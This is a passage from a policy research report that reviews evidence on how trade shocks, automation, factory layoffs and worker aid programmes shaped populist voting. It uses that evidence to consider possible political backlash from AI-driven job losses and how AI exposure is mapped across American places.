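| Chance of electing a conservative Republican, 2002–16 | +13.2 points | 1.7 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–16 | +1.0 point | 1.9 |

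Donations from moderates did not clearly increase. "Conservative" here means a Republican whose donors were further to the right than those of the party's median member of Congress in 2002.

Import exposure had a large effect on seats but no clear effect on the Republican share of the congressional vote, where the estimate was slightly negative. Republicans seem to have gained votes in close districts, where a few points can decide the winner, while Democrats gained votes in districts that were already safe for one party. Conservative Republicans won seats mostly from moderate Democrats.

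Exposure to Chinese imports helped conservative Republicans in districts where non-Hispanic white people were a majority and liberal Democrats in the rest. In those other districts, liberal Democrats' chance of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, while moderate Democrats' chance fell by almost as much. Republicans gained overall because 370 of the 432 districts had white majorities and because replacing one Democrat with another does not change the party's number of seats. Autor and colleagues caution that splitting the districts by racial majority increases the risk of false positives.

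If lost income alone determined how people voted, the same shock should have moved both kinds of district in the same direction. Voters competing for scarce public money may have turned to politicians they saw as defenders of their own group. Hardship may also have strengthened racial and ethnic identities, which politicians then exploited. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Both fit the comparison between Danatbank and Dresdner Bank, where the political effect of a bank failure depended on whom people blamed.

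### How much weight the political results can bear

The 2020 study describes its findings as "strong though not definitive evidence" of a political realignment. That is a fair description of the overall pattern, since television audiences, donations and elections all changed, but it overstates the strength of some individual results.

Several *t*-values in the table are close to or below the usual threshold, and the study did not adjust its standard errors to account for distant places having similar industries. In the research on jobs, the simpler of the two corrections roughly doubled the margin of error for total employment but increased it by only about a fifth for wages. If the margins here grew by a fifth, only the turnout result would remain above the threshold, and if they doubled, no result in the table would.

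The timing is also a problem, because most of the import surge was over by 2008 but the effect on Republican seats first appeared in 2010. By then the country had been through a financial crisis, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was bringing new candidates into Congress. Exposed districts may have reacted more strongly to those events because of the earlier job losses, but they may also have differed in some other way that began to matter only in 2010. Timing is less of a problem for the shift towards Fox News, because most of that shift had occurred by November 2008.

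Studies also disagree about which party benefited. Autor and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Che and colleagues, which covered elections from 1992 to 2008 and found that freer trade with China seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates. The two studies cover different years and use different controls, so both could be right. Perhaps voters in exposed places first turned to the Democrats, who were then more sceptical of trade, and moved to the Republicans later.

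In their best-known result, from a related note on the 2016 presidential election, the economists calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and with them the presidency, if Chinese import competition had grown half as much between 2000 and 2014. Donald Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect was enough to change the outcome. As with the German seats in 1932, many other factors that shifted the vote by a point could also be called decisive.

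The calculation also leaves out any effect of imports that was the same across the country, such as anger about lost factories among people who had never lived near one. It also takes the candidates as given, although without the China shock Trump might have run a different campaign or the Republicans might have chosen someone else.

The main lesson for the third link of the chain is that a fairly small loss of local employment may be enough to produce backlash and populist gains. The study does not show extremism as this report defines it, because a more conservative or more liberal member of Congress can still accept democratic rules, and the donor data do not measure whether members do.

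### Tariffs that won votes without restoring jobs

Backlash can also change policy without changing who holds office. Autor and colleagues cite a study by Feigenbaum and Hall, who found that members of Congress from districts more exposed to Chinese imports voted more often for protectionist trade bills but did not systematically change how they voted on other issues. The effect on trade votes was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts and about twice as large in competitive ones.

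In 2018 and 2019 President Trump imposed tariffs on many imports, particularly from China, and promised that factory jobs would return. Autor and others studied the tariffs' effects in *Help for the Heartland?* (2024). According to Equitable Growth's summary of the evidence, the promised growth in manufacturing jobs did not happen, and consumer prices rose. Yet people in areas whose industries the tariffs protected became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to support Trump in the 2020 election.

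Voters may not have known that the policy was failing, or may have expected the jobs to come later. But in a 2019 poll, 80% of Republican voters favoured the tariffs and 37% agreed that they hurt the United States more than China, so at least 17% must have held both views (80 + 37 − 100). These voters may have valued a president who took their side, or thought the harm worth accepting to put pressure on China.

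The tariff evidence bears on the fourth link because it shows how voters with economic grievances can reward a poorly aimed policy. A government that gains votes from a visible measure has less reason to check whether it works, and the same could be true of a measure against AI. The comparison is limited because tariffs were a familiar remedy for foreign competition and gave voters a foreign country to blame. Gains in protected areas also do not show that the tariffs increased Trump's vote nationally. Higher prices may have reduced his support everywhere, and he lost the 2020 election.

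## Observational studies: factory closures, robots and farm machines

Voters who lose work to imports can blame a foreign country and ask for tariffs. They have no foreign country to blame when a machine replaces them, so the backlash against Chinese imports may be a poor guide to how voters would react to AI. Researchers have looked for similar political effects after employers installed farm machines and robots, and after factory layoffs, whatever the cause. Employers chose where to install machines and lay off workers, so each study needs a way to separate the effects of those decisions from other changes in the same places.

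### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830–32

The Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history, began in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers and village craftsmen set fires, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. The economy was growing, but workers received little of the gain. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) cites estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14%.

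Many labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, the work of beating grain out of its husks. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, traced the spread of these machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and a set of farm surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes where they found a machine and in 13.6% of the others.

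Farmers might have bought fewer machines where labourers were already restless, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where the machines spread. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on England's heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although clay had made no clear difference to unrest in earlier decades. With this method, each recorded machine is associated with about 6.6 extra riots, while a simple comparison gives 0.35.

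The larger figure is too high to take literally. The study recorded about 600 machines, which at 6.6 riots each would account for nearly 4,000 riots, but the data contain only about 3,000. The margin of error is wide, roughly 3 to 10 riots per machine, so the true figure may be much lower. Wheat districts may also have had another reason to riot in 1830, such as that year's poor harvest. But both methods link threshing machines to more riots, and the rioters' targets support that link, since they included 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

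The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong near the manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, as it was further away. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. These are simple comparisons without the soil method, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the American farm crisis, in which jobs in the cities probably helped to keep the countryside peaceful. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that there will always be someone to start one, and that the thing to explain is the conditions that let it spread.

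The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting then slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. This is relevant to the fourth link of the chain because it suggests that unrest can hold back a technology without any law against it. Farmers and inventors may also have avoided those areas because they were poor.

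Caprettini and Voth list several reasons why the same thing has rarely happened since. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the machines took it away quickly. The machines created no skilled jobs, because women and boys could run them. Later technologies mostly displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, and did so more slowly. Most English labourers also had no vote, so they could not punish a government in elections.

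### Robots and elections

Frey and colleagues examined whether robots helped Donald Trump in the 2016 election. They measured each commuting zone's exposure much as the China shock studies did, but used the robots each industry installed between 2011 and 2015 instead of imports. The outcome was Trump's gain over Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012, in each of 3,108 counties.

Trump gained 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the counties, since it shrinks to about 0.4 points after controls for demographics, types of industry, Chinese imports and state. When Frey and colleagues instead predicted exposure from each place's industries in 1980, the gap was about 0.9 points.

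This prediction avoids some distortions, such as those caused by a recent local slump that changed a town's mix of industries. But it still relies on the robots that American industries installed, so it cannot separate the effects of robots from the effects of anything else happening to those industries. A second version used robot adoption in Europe, which would help with this problem. But with the full set of controls, it predicted American exposure so poorly that the result is uninformative.

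Frey and colleagues then estimated how the election would have gone with a smaller increase in robots. The table shows Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton in percentage points, with a minus sign where Clinton would have won.

| | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
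| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

Clinton wins the presidency only in the last column, and only because she wins Pennsylvania by a few hundred votes out of more than six million. That calculation uses the estimate of 0.9 points. With the estimate of 0.4 points, she would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won. The effect also seems large given that the United States had only about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015. Exposure to robots may partly reflect the longer decline of the industries that use them.

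European evidence comes closer to individual voters. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A new robot can raise an engineer's pay and cost a welder in the same town a job, and Anelli and colleagues argue that a comparison of regions may miss this. They therefore estimated exposure for each person in three steps:

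1. They predicted which occupations the person would probably have had in the labour market as it was before automation.
2. They scored how easily machines could do the work of those occupations.
3. They multiplied this by the pace of robot adoption in that country and year.

The first step matters because automation may already have affected which job a person has. If the study used only current jobs, a former welder who now drives a delivery van would look safe from robots.

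People who were more exposed were more likely to support the radical right, even after controls for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. An earlier working paper by Anelli and the same colleagues suggests some of the steps linking exposure to this support. More exposed people viewed economic conditions more negatively, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

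Colantone says in an article from Bocconi University that people who lose from globalisation and people who lose from automation tend to vote in similar ways. But import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that install robots are usually successful and produce income that a government could tax and share. With AI, that income might go to companies in another region or country, where the local government could not tax it.

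A backlash therefore seems able to begin without a foreign culprit, but politicians may still supply one. Trump barely mentioned technology in the 2016 campaign and promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing. Broz, Frieden and Weymouth explain this choice in *Populism in Place* by saying that governments can change trade policy but have no comparable control over technological change. Yet in a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35% gave technology replacing jobs as a reason and 32% gave jobs going overseas. People who lost work to robots could still vote for a campaign against imports and immigration, and their anger then put little pressure on the firms that made or used robots.

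### Factory layoffs and declining towns

The effects of imports and automation are hard to separate because firms often automate to compete with imports. *Gone For Good* (Baccini and Weymouth, 2021) avoids this problem by counting all manufacturing layoffs, whatever their cause. It uses layoff data by race for about 3,000 counties and survey answers from 63,605 people about the 2016 election.

Counties where more white factory workers lost jobs between 2012 and 2015 moved away from the Democrats, by about 0.15 percentage points for each additional white layoff per 100 workers. The same number of non-white layoffs was associated with a Democratic gain of about 0.13 points. In the survey, the gap between white and Black support for Clinton widened by about two percentage points for each additional layoff per 100 workers.

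Baccini and Weymouth calculate that the Democratic share would have been 3.6% higher if every county had had few white layoffs. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate that each additional white layoff per 100 workers lowered the share by 0.15 points. A loss of 3.6 points would require about 25 additional white layoffs per 100 workers, but only about a tenth of American workers were in manufacturing. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

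The evidence for even the direction of the effect has a weakness. To reduce the influence of local events, the study predicted each county's layoffs from the share of its jobs that were in factories and the layoff rate in the rest of the country. That rate is nearly the same for every county, so the prediction mostly reflects the county's share of factory jobs. Unlike the China shock design, it doesn't distinguish towns that make furniture from towns that make food, and anything else that drew factory towns to Trump could look like an effect of layoffs.

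The candidates also seem to have mattered. The effect of white layoffs was less than half as large in 2012 as in 2016, and there was no clear effect in 2008, when a Republican was in the White House. Baccini and Weymouth argue that Trump appealed more openly to white identity than Romney had, but three elections are too few to test this properly.

Layoffs in services had no detectable effect on the 2016 vote. Service workers who lost jobs in those years could usually find similar ones, whereas workers from a closed factory often cannot find another job that pays as well. A factory closure is also a visible local event. AI could displace many office workers, who might not find similar jobs if it had taken over their occupation.

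Broz and colleagues study the longer decline of American manufacturing, which fell from 26% of the labour force in 1970 to less than 10% in 2016. Much of the loss therefore came before the surge of Chinese imports. Trump's vote share relative to Romney's was about half a point higher in counties where the manufacturing share fell by 11 percentage points more. The relationship was the same when they controlled for Chinese imports. The study did not use an instrument, so this is only a correlation, and half a point is a small difference given 45 years of decline.

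Broz and colleagues argue that researchers should study the whole community, because the damage reaches people who never worked in a factory. A well-paid homeowner in the steel town of Gary, Indiana, might gain from cheap imports but lose more as their house loses value. Local tax revenue also drops, and schools get worse. Broz and colleagues cite an estimate that each lost factory job costs 1.6 other jobs nearby. That is three times the ratio in this report's worked example, but Autor and colleagues' first China shock study implies a ratio of only about 0.3, so the multiplier is very uncertain.

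Europe shows a similar pattern. Broz and colleagues cite research by Colantone and Stanig which found that western European districts more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties, and that exposed parts of Britain were more likely to vote to leave the European Union in 2016. Park's recalculation removed the statistical significance of one well-known European estimate, so the size of such effects should be treated with caution.

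### Losing a job and fearing a loss of status

Layoffs might change votes because the people who lost their jobs are angry, or because their neighbours fear losing theirs too. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. Baccini and Weymouth used a survey of about 1,700 people to compare white and non-white residents of the same congressional districts. Where there had been more layoffs, white residents were gloomier about the national economy and about the average person's chance to get ahead, but not about their own finances. The researchers interpret this as fear of losing status, although the survey did not ask about status directly.

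The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, draws the same distinction in its summary of a study of the "losers of automation". The radical right gains most from people who are just getting by and expect their position to worsen, such as workers in routine jobs. People who are already poor or unemployed are more likely to lose interest in politics. The political scientist Thomas Kurer similarly argues, based on surveys that follow the same people over time, that the populist right's main source of support is routine workers who keep their jobs but see their standing decline. This research is limited because surveys rarely measure how much people fear automation, so researchers often infer the fear from a person's occupation.

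If this is right, counting lost jobs understates the number of people who might join a backlash. When an occupation loses a tenth of its jobs, nine worried workers remain for every one displaced, and those who remain are more likely to vote. Aid for the unemployed would also miss most of the people whose votes are changing. But fear of decline seems mainly to change how people vote, rather than lead them to riot or protest. The labourers who rioted in 1830 had lost income they needed to survive the winter, and those who joined the German farm protests were poorer as well as afraid.

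Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 and found that digital technology benefited those with middling or high levels of education. These workers then became more likely to vote, and more likely to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government. Research on angry regions can easily miss them because they are content and live in many places.

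An invented example shows how winners could cancel the national effect but not the local one. Suppose AI makes each loser 5 percentage points more likely to vote for a populist party and each winner 1 point less likely. If 10% of the country's voters lose and 60% gain, the populist share falls slightly:

(0.10 × 5) − (0.60 × 1) = −0.1 points

In a town where 40% lose and 30% gain, it rises:

(0.40 × 5) − (0.30 × 1) = 1.7 points

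An electoral system that gives seats to local winners, as in Britain and the United States, could turn the second result into political power even though the first is close to zero. AI could also displace professionals whom computers helped for twenty years.

### Culture, immigration and economic loss

Many political scientists doubt that economic shocks explain much of the rise of populism. Yotam Margalit argues that such shocks account for only a modest share of the populist vote, and that concerns about immigration and cultural change probably account for more. The figures in these studies support his first claim. Robot exposure alone explains less than 9% of the differences between counties in Trump's gains. With all controls included, its own contribution is only about 0.6 to 4%, depending on the method (0.08² and 0.19²). A county's age structure, education and racial make-up predicted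 its vote much better than robot exposure did.

Surveys often find only a weak link between people's own economic experiences and their political views, as Broz and colleagues acknowledge. Debt does not always produce a backlash either. Baccini and Weymouth cite a study by Hall, Yoder and Karandikar, which found that in the years after 2008, voters in American counties with larger increases in home foreclosures did not punish the president's party more than voters in other counties did. This is evidence against the view that credit losses are especially dangerous politically, which rests mainly on the cases of Germany and Hungary. But the study measured votes against the president's party, so it may have missed debtors who turned to populists within either party.

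The economist Dani Rodrik asks why economic dislocation has helped nativist parties on the right when other parties might have seemed more likely to gain. A laid-off worker who wanted only money would have good reason to choose a party that promised higher benefits. If laid-off workers instead choose a party that promises less immigration, culture must be playing some part.

An economic factor that explains little of the populist vote can still decide an election as close as the one in 2016, but so can a cultural factor with an effect of the same size.

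A more important reply is that economic loss can strengthen cultural grievances. Broz and colleagues cite evidence that people harmed by the recession after 2008 became more opposed to immigration. They also cite a British study linking local exposure to Chinese imports with more authoritarian attitudes. Anelli and colleagues found that automation had an effect of its own and also interacted with nativism and the other attitudes they measured.

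This makes it difficult to divide the populist vote into economic and cultural shares. Suppose a plant closure makes a worker hostile to immigrants, and the worker votes for the radical right because of that hostility. A study that controls for attitudes to immigration would attribute the vote to culture, although the worker might have voted differently had the plant stayed open. If layoffs change votes only where people already resent immigrants, a study that ignores this resentment would make the opposite mistake and attribute the whole effect to economics.

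The third link of the chain depends more on how much a further shock would add to populism than on how much of past populism economics explains. Even if culture explains most of the existing populist vote, a sudden loss of work could still increase it. The measured effects are mostly about a percentage point or less, but they come from gradual changes that eliminated a small share of jobs in most places. None of the election studies covers a modern town that lost a fifth of its employment in a few years, so they cannot show whether the political effect would grow in proportion to the job losses.

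Which party gained might depend on who was organising the people affected. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of trade unions partly explains why economic distress has helped the right. They were collecting data on union membership to test this. Unions once gave many factory workers an economic explanation for their losses and a party to vote for, but many of the office workers most exposed to AI have never belonged to a union.

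## Policy evaluations: does help for displaced workers reduce backlash?

When an economy grows, the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. If profits rise by $10 billion while a region's wages fall by $5 billion, the government could tax the profits, replace the lost wages in full and leave the owners $5 billion richer. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts that the economist Nicholas Kaldor made this argument about lower tariffs in 1939. The argument implies that backlash against growth comes from a failure to compensate the losers, since the gains were large enough to do so. In *AI’s Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions that Govern Its Use*, Stout (2025) similarly blames the lasting harm from Chinese imports on weak retraining, inadequate safety nets and low mobility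 rather than on trade itself.

The argument that aid for displaced workers reduces backlash depends on the economic claim that aid can restore what people lost and the political claim that people who get it will not turn against the change. It also depends on the aid actually being paid. Hyman (2018) points out in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that under a common economic test, freer trade counts as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

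### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

The longest test of both claims is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs. Three or more laid-off workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre could petition the Department of Labor. An investigator decided whether imports or a move of production abroad had caused the layoffs. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at that plant within a three-year window. These workers could take free training for up to three years and draw extended unemployment benefits while they trained. By Hyman's figures, the median annual amounts between 2001 and 2016 were $7,500 for training and $15,000 for income support, so two years of both cost the government about $45,000.

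Most eligible workers never enrolled. Hyman cites an estimate that only 25 to 45% of those offered TAA took it up, and many displaced workers never got an offer. TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, which Equitable Growth compares with the 2 million jobs the United States may have lost to Chinese imports. This comparison understates the programme's reach, because the 2 million is a total for several years. At 130,000 a year, TAA would have covered about 900,000 people in seven years, though some of them had lost work to imports from other countries. Fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

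*Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a study of 20 years of petitions, estimates that the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme was 1.7 to 3.3 times as responsive as earlier research had suggested. The first China shock study found that TAA paid exposed places an extra 23 cents per resident, so even the top of that range implies only 76 cents.

The programme's size also depended on who was in power. Officials approved 81% of claims in 1980 but less than 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration became stricter. TAA lapsed in 2022 when Congress did not renew it, and it now serves only workers approved before then.

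### Effects on work and earnings

People who enrol in training may be more ambitious than those who do not, or have worse prospects, so comparing the two groups directly can mislead. In 2012 the research organisation Mathematica compared TAA participants with similar unemployed people outside the programme. After four years the participants had nearly caught up with the comparison group in pay and employment, but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. However, many participants finished training during the deep recession after 2008, and four years may be too short for the benefits to appear.

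Hyman found a better comparison, between workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators and workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, and the department assigned cases mainly by workload and industry experience. If a lenient investigator approves 80% of petitions and a strict one approves 60%, and each handles 100 similar plants, 20 more plants get aid under the lenient investigator only because of who handled the petitions. Any difference in later earnings between the two groups of workers is then probably due to TAA.

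Using records on about 300,000 displaced workers, Hyman found that approval for assistance raised earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years, although workers gave up roughly $10,000 of income while training. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. The advantage shrank each year and had disappeared by the tenth, perhaps because the skills went out of date.

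The direction of this result is more certain than its size. If $50,000 is the average gain for everyone approved, and only 25 to 45% of them enrolled, participants must have gained an average of between $110,000 and $200,000. That is hard to believe for a short vocational course. Hyman limited the sample to workers who were likely to enrol, which reduces the implied gain by an unclear amount. The sample also mainly represents workers from stand-alone rural factories, who may have had unusually few alternatives.

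In areas with high unemployment, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Aid can therefore help people out of the mobility trap. But Hyman attributes the moves more to the training than to the cash, whereas in Delli Gatti and colleagues' model, a lack of savings keeps people in place.

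From 2009 TAA also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job. It paid up to half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) compares workers who were displaced just before and just after turning 50. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years and earnings by more than $18,000 over four years. Extra tax revenue and lower unemployment payments covered the whole cost.

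This is the most encouraging result in the economic evidence, but it may not hold for workers displaced by AI. Liberty Street Economics warns that employers might offer lower wages if many applicants had wage insurance. The programme also paid at most $10,000, which would cover little of the loss for a lawyer whose salary fell from $150,000 to $75,000. And wage insurance pays only people who find another job.

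### Effects on votes

Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, used petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to measure local job losses from foreign competition before the 2004 presidential election. These losses reduced President George W. Bush's vote more than other job losses did, but the effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for aid. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Margalit's estimates of the overall effect as about 0.2 percentage points nationally, but 4 points or more in the hardest-hit counties. Aid could therefore do little for a president's national vote, but it might matter in a few places.

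Later studies also link aid to less backlash. Ritchie and You (2021), in *Trump and trade*, found that TAA benefits were associated with modestly lower support for Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primaries and general election. Aid also seems to reduce demands for trade protection. Kim and Pelc, in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, found that counties with a history of successful TAA petitions made fewer requests for trade barriers, while rejected petitions had no such effect.

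These studies mostly compare places, and places that win aid may differ from places that don't. For example, a strong union can help its members file a good petition and also persuade them to vote Democratic. Margalit checked one version of this problem and found that officials had not rejected more petitions in Democratic areas.

Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, come closer to a fair test by studying how long workers waited for decisions on their petitions. The law gave investigators 40 days to decide, but in 2009 they took 153 on average. Some investigators were habitually slower than others, so luck partly determined which counties waited longest. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, an extra delay of about 100 days raised Trump's share of the vote in 2016 by about 3 percentage points. The effect was similar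 whether the investigator approved or denied the petition. Union members in places with slow decisions also became more critical of the president, while other residents did not, probably because unions spread the news.

An effect of three points seems too large. In Autor and colleagues' study, a large difference in exposure to Chinese imports raised the Republican presidential vote by only about one point, and slow paperwork is unlikely to have moved three times as many votes as the imports that caused the layoffs. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a government can judge its aid only by how much it eventually pays.

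### British benefit cuts and the Brexit vote

From 2010 the British government cut or froze many benefits for people of working age while protecting state pensions, which allows a test of whether withdrawing aid increases backlash. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2019) uses data from every British election since 2000 and surveys that followed the same people over time. Support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, grew faster where the cuts had more effect. People who lost particular benefits also became more likely to feel that public officials did not care about them.

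In a reply to critics, Fetzer attributes 6 to 11 percentage points of the 52% vote for Leave in 2016 to austerity. A shift of two points would have reversed the result, so austerity could have been decisive even if its true effect were a third of the lower estimate.

Some of the effect may have other causes. The cuts were largest in places with many claimants, which were already poorer, so anything else that changed in poor areas after 2010 could look like an effect of austerity. The surveys of individuals reduce this problem but do not remove it. UKIP also changed its strategy in those years. Fetzer found no sign that the party had started to target areas with large cuts, but acknowledges that the data are imperfect. About half of UKIP voters said in 2014 that the cuts had gone too far, and only about 6% wanted them to go much further, which counts against the objection that these voters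 wanted more austerity.

Austerity added to the harm from trade. Benefit claims had risen steadily in parts of Britain that lost work to Chinese imports, and the government then cut benefits for the people who had lost their jobs. Fetzer also argues that without austerity there might have been no Brexit referendum. In 2015 many former Liberal Democrat voters in areas with large cuts switched to UKIP, which helped the Conservatives win a majority. Prime Minister David Cameron, who had expected another coalition, then had to keep his promise to hold the referendum. If Fetzer is right, a local grievance about benefits changed national policy on a largely unrelated matter.

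The British case shows that withdrawing aid can provoke a backlash, but new aid might not reduce backlash by as much. People may resent losing a benefit they relied on more than they reward a government for introducing one.

### Why money may not be enough

Evidence on technology supports the idea that compensation reduces backlash less than evidence on trade does. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) combined 20 waves of an international survey with data on early retirement benefits, public services and labour market rules. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. More generous policies made little difference, and where they did have an effect, they increased both tendencies.

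Countries with many anxious workers may spend more on helping them because of that anxiety, which would hide some of the benefit. Gingrich also compared national policies, so the study does not show how individual workers responded to the payments they received. But the result makes sense if, as Kurer argues, the populist right draws mainly on people who still have jobs, since unemployment aid gives them nothing. The Institute for the Future of Work summarises Gingrich's explanation as material losses moving voters to the left and lost status moving them to the populist right.

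A benefit may remind people of the status they have lost. By the 1970s American unions were calling TAA "burial insurance", because it helped workers only after they had lost the jobs they wanted to keep. Politicians can also make aid less attractive. In separate work, Kim and Pelc found that when members of Congress criticised TAA, fewer people in their districts applied and more seemed to turn to disability payments, which are less likely to lead to another job.

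Aid to individuals also does little for a place in decline. Retraining a steelworker does not restore the value of a neighbour's house or the local school's tax revenue. If the worker moves away for a new job, local shops lose another customer. TAA's attempts to help whole communities were too small to evaluate. Congress added one such scheme in 1993 for counties that lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada, but it took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total.

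A much larger programme, the Tennessee Valley Authority, built dams and other infrastructure in a poor part of the American South from 1933. The economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found in 2014 that manufacturing employment in the region kept growing for decades after the federal subsidies ended, while the gains in farm employment disappeared. Hyman's trainees, by contrast, had lost their advantage after ten years. But Kline and Moretti also estimated that losses in other regions offset much of what the valley gained from factories clustering there. They did not measure effects on voting, and investment that takes decades to pay off would come too late to calm voters during a sudden collapse.

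### Proposals for AI

Equitable Growth notes that officials, members of Congress and AI companies have cited TAA as a model, often with little thought about why it disappointed. Its examples include the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (a Senate bill from December 2025) and an October 2025 Anthropic paper on policy responses, whose options include adjustment assistance and taxes on computing. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and a shorter working week. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, had earlier suggested extending TAA to automation through an official list of affected occupations.

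Garekar (2026) reports in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock to create a sovereign wealth fund, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. President Trump was preparing to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders.

| Proposal | Earlier failure it addresses | Remaining weakness |
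|---|---|---|
| Adjustment assistance for AI | TAA excluded people displaced by technology | Officials must decide whether AI caused a layoff |
| List of affected occupations | Slow decisions on individual layoffs | The list may lag behind the technology |
| Taxes on computing or data centres | Too little money, and no direct payment from winners to losers | Revenue alone does not reach displaced workers |
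| Public wealth fund | Aid misses people who keep their jobs but fall behind | Spreads money thinly across the country |
| Shorter working week | Cash does not replace work | May raise the cost of employing people |
| Aid triggered by displacement data | Aid waits for Congress to act | Depends on measuring the right thing |

All of these were still proposals in June 2026, when Garekar described Washington's response as fragmented. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had proposed to close what remained of TAA and, according to Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, had cut other federal programmes that help workers learn new skills.

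Deciding who qualifies for help could be even harder with AI than with trade. Customs records show what a country imports, but a firm that uses AI may also be laying off workers because it is losing customers or hired too many people earlier. Equitable Growth therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with extra help for particular groups. That would also avoid giving a lawyer displaced by AI more help than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

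Automatic aid has a discouraging precedent. In 1974 Congress created a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but no administration ever put it into effect. The national unemployment rate would be a poor trigger for automatic aid because it can fall when people stop looking for work and would barely change if a single commuting zone lost jobs. For the kind of collapse this report considers, the number of people employed in each local area would be a better trigger.

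A wealth fund would reach everyone but give displaced workers little. If it paid out 4% a year, each of about 270 million American adults would get roughly $150 a year for every $1 trillion in the fund. A shorter working week would help displaced workers more directly by saving some jobs. If AI took over half the work in an industry and the working week fell from 40 hours to 32, firms would need 62.5% of their former staff instead of 50%. But if weekly pay stayed the same, each hour of work would cost 25% more, giving firms another reason to automate.

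Aid designed for factory workers might also be too small to prevent the credit losses that helped extremists in Germany and Hungary. The household in this report's earlier example pays $24,000 a year on its mortgage, while TAA's median income support was $15,000. Without savings or a second income, the household could lose its home even if the aid arrived on time.

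## Estimates and job data: whom AI could displace and where they live

To help a town before AI ruins its main industry, a government would need to know which towns are in danger. Researchers have mapped the American jobs that AI could affect, but they disagree about where losses would fall. *AI versus the China Shock* (June 2026), by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, concludes that any losses would be spread fairly evenly across the country and would fall mostly on people who could cope with them. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, predicts that the losses would cluster in "wired belts", the cities and university towns where many knowledge workers live. Local collapse, the second link of the chain, is much more likely if Digital Planet is right.

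### From tasks to places

Both maps start from lists of tasks. The US government's O*NET database describes each occupation as a set of tasks. In a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, human experts and an early version of the AI model GPT-4 each rated whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes, and their ratings largely agreed. If AI could speed up 12 of an occupation's 20 tasks this much, the occupation's exposure is 60%.

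The Economic Innovation Group uses this rating alone. Digital Planet averages it with two others, which measure how well the work suits machine learning and how much past advances in AI have affected the abilities it requires. The Eloundou rating has the largest weight, about 46%. The exposure of a place is then the average exposure of its workers:

exposure of a place = sum over all occupations of (workers × exposure of the occupation) ÷ all workers

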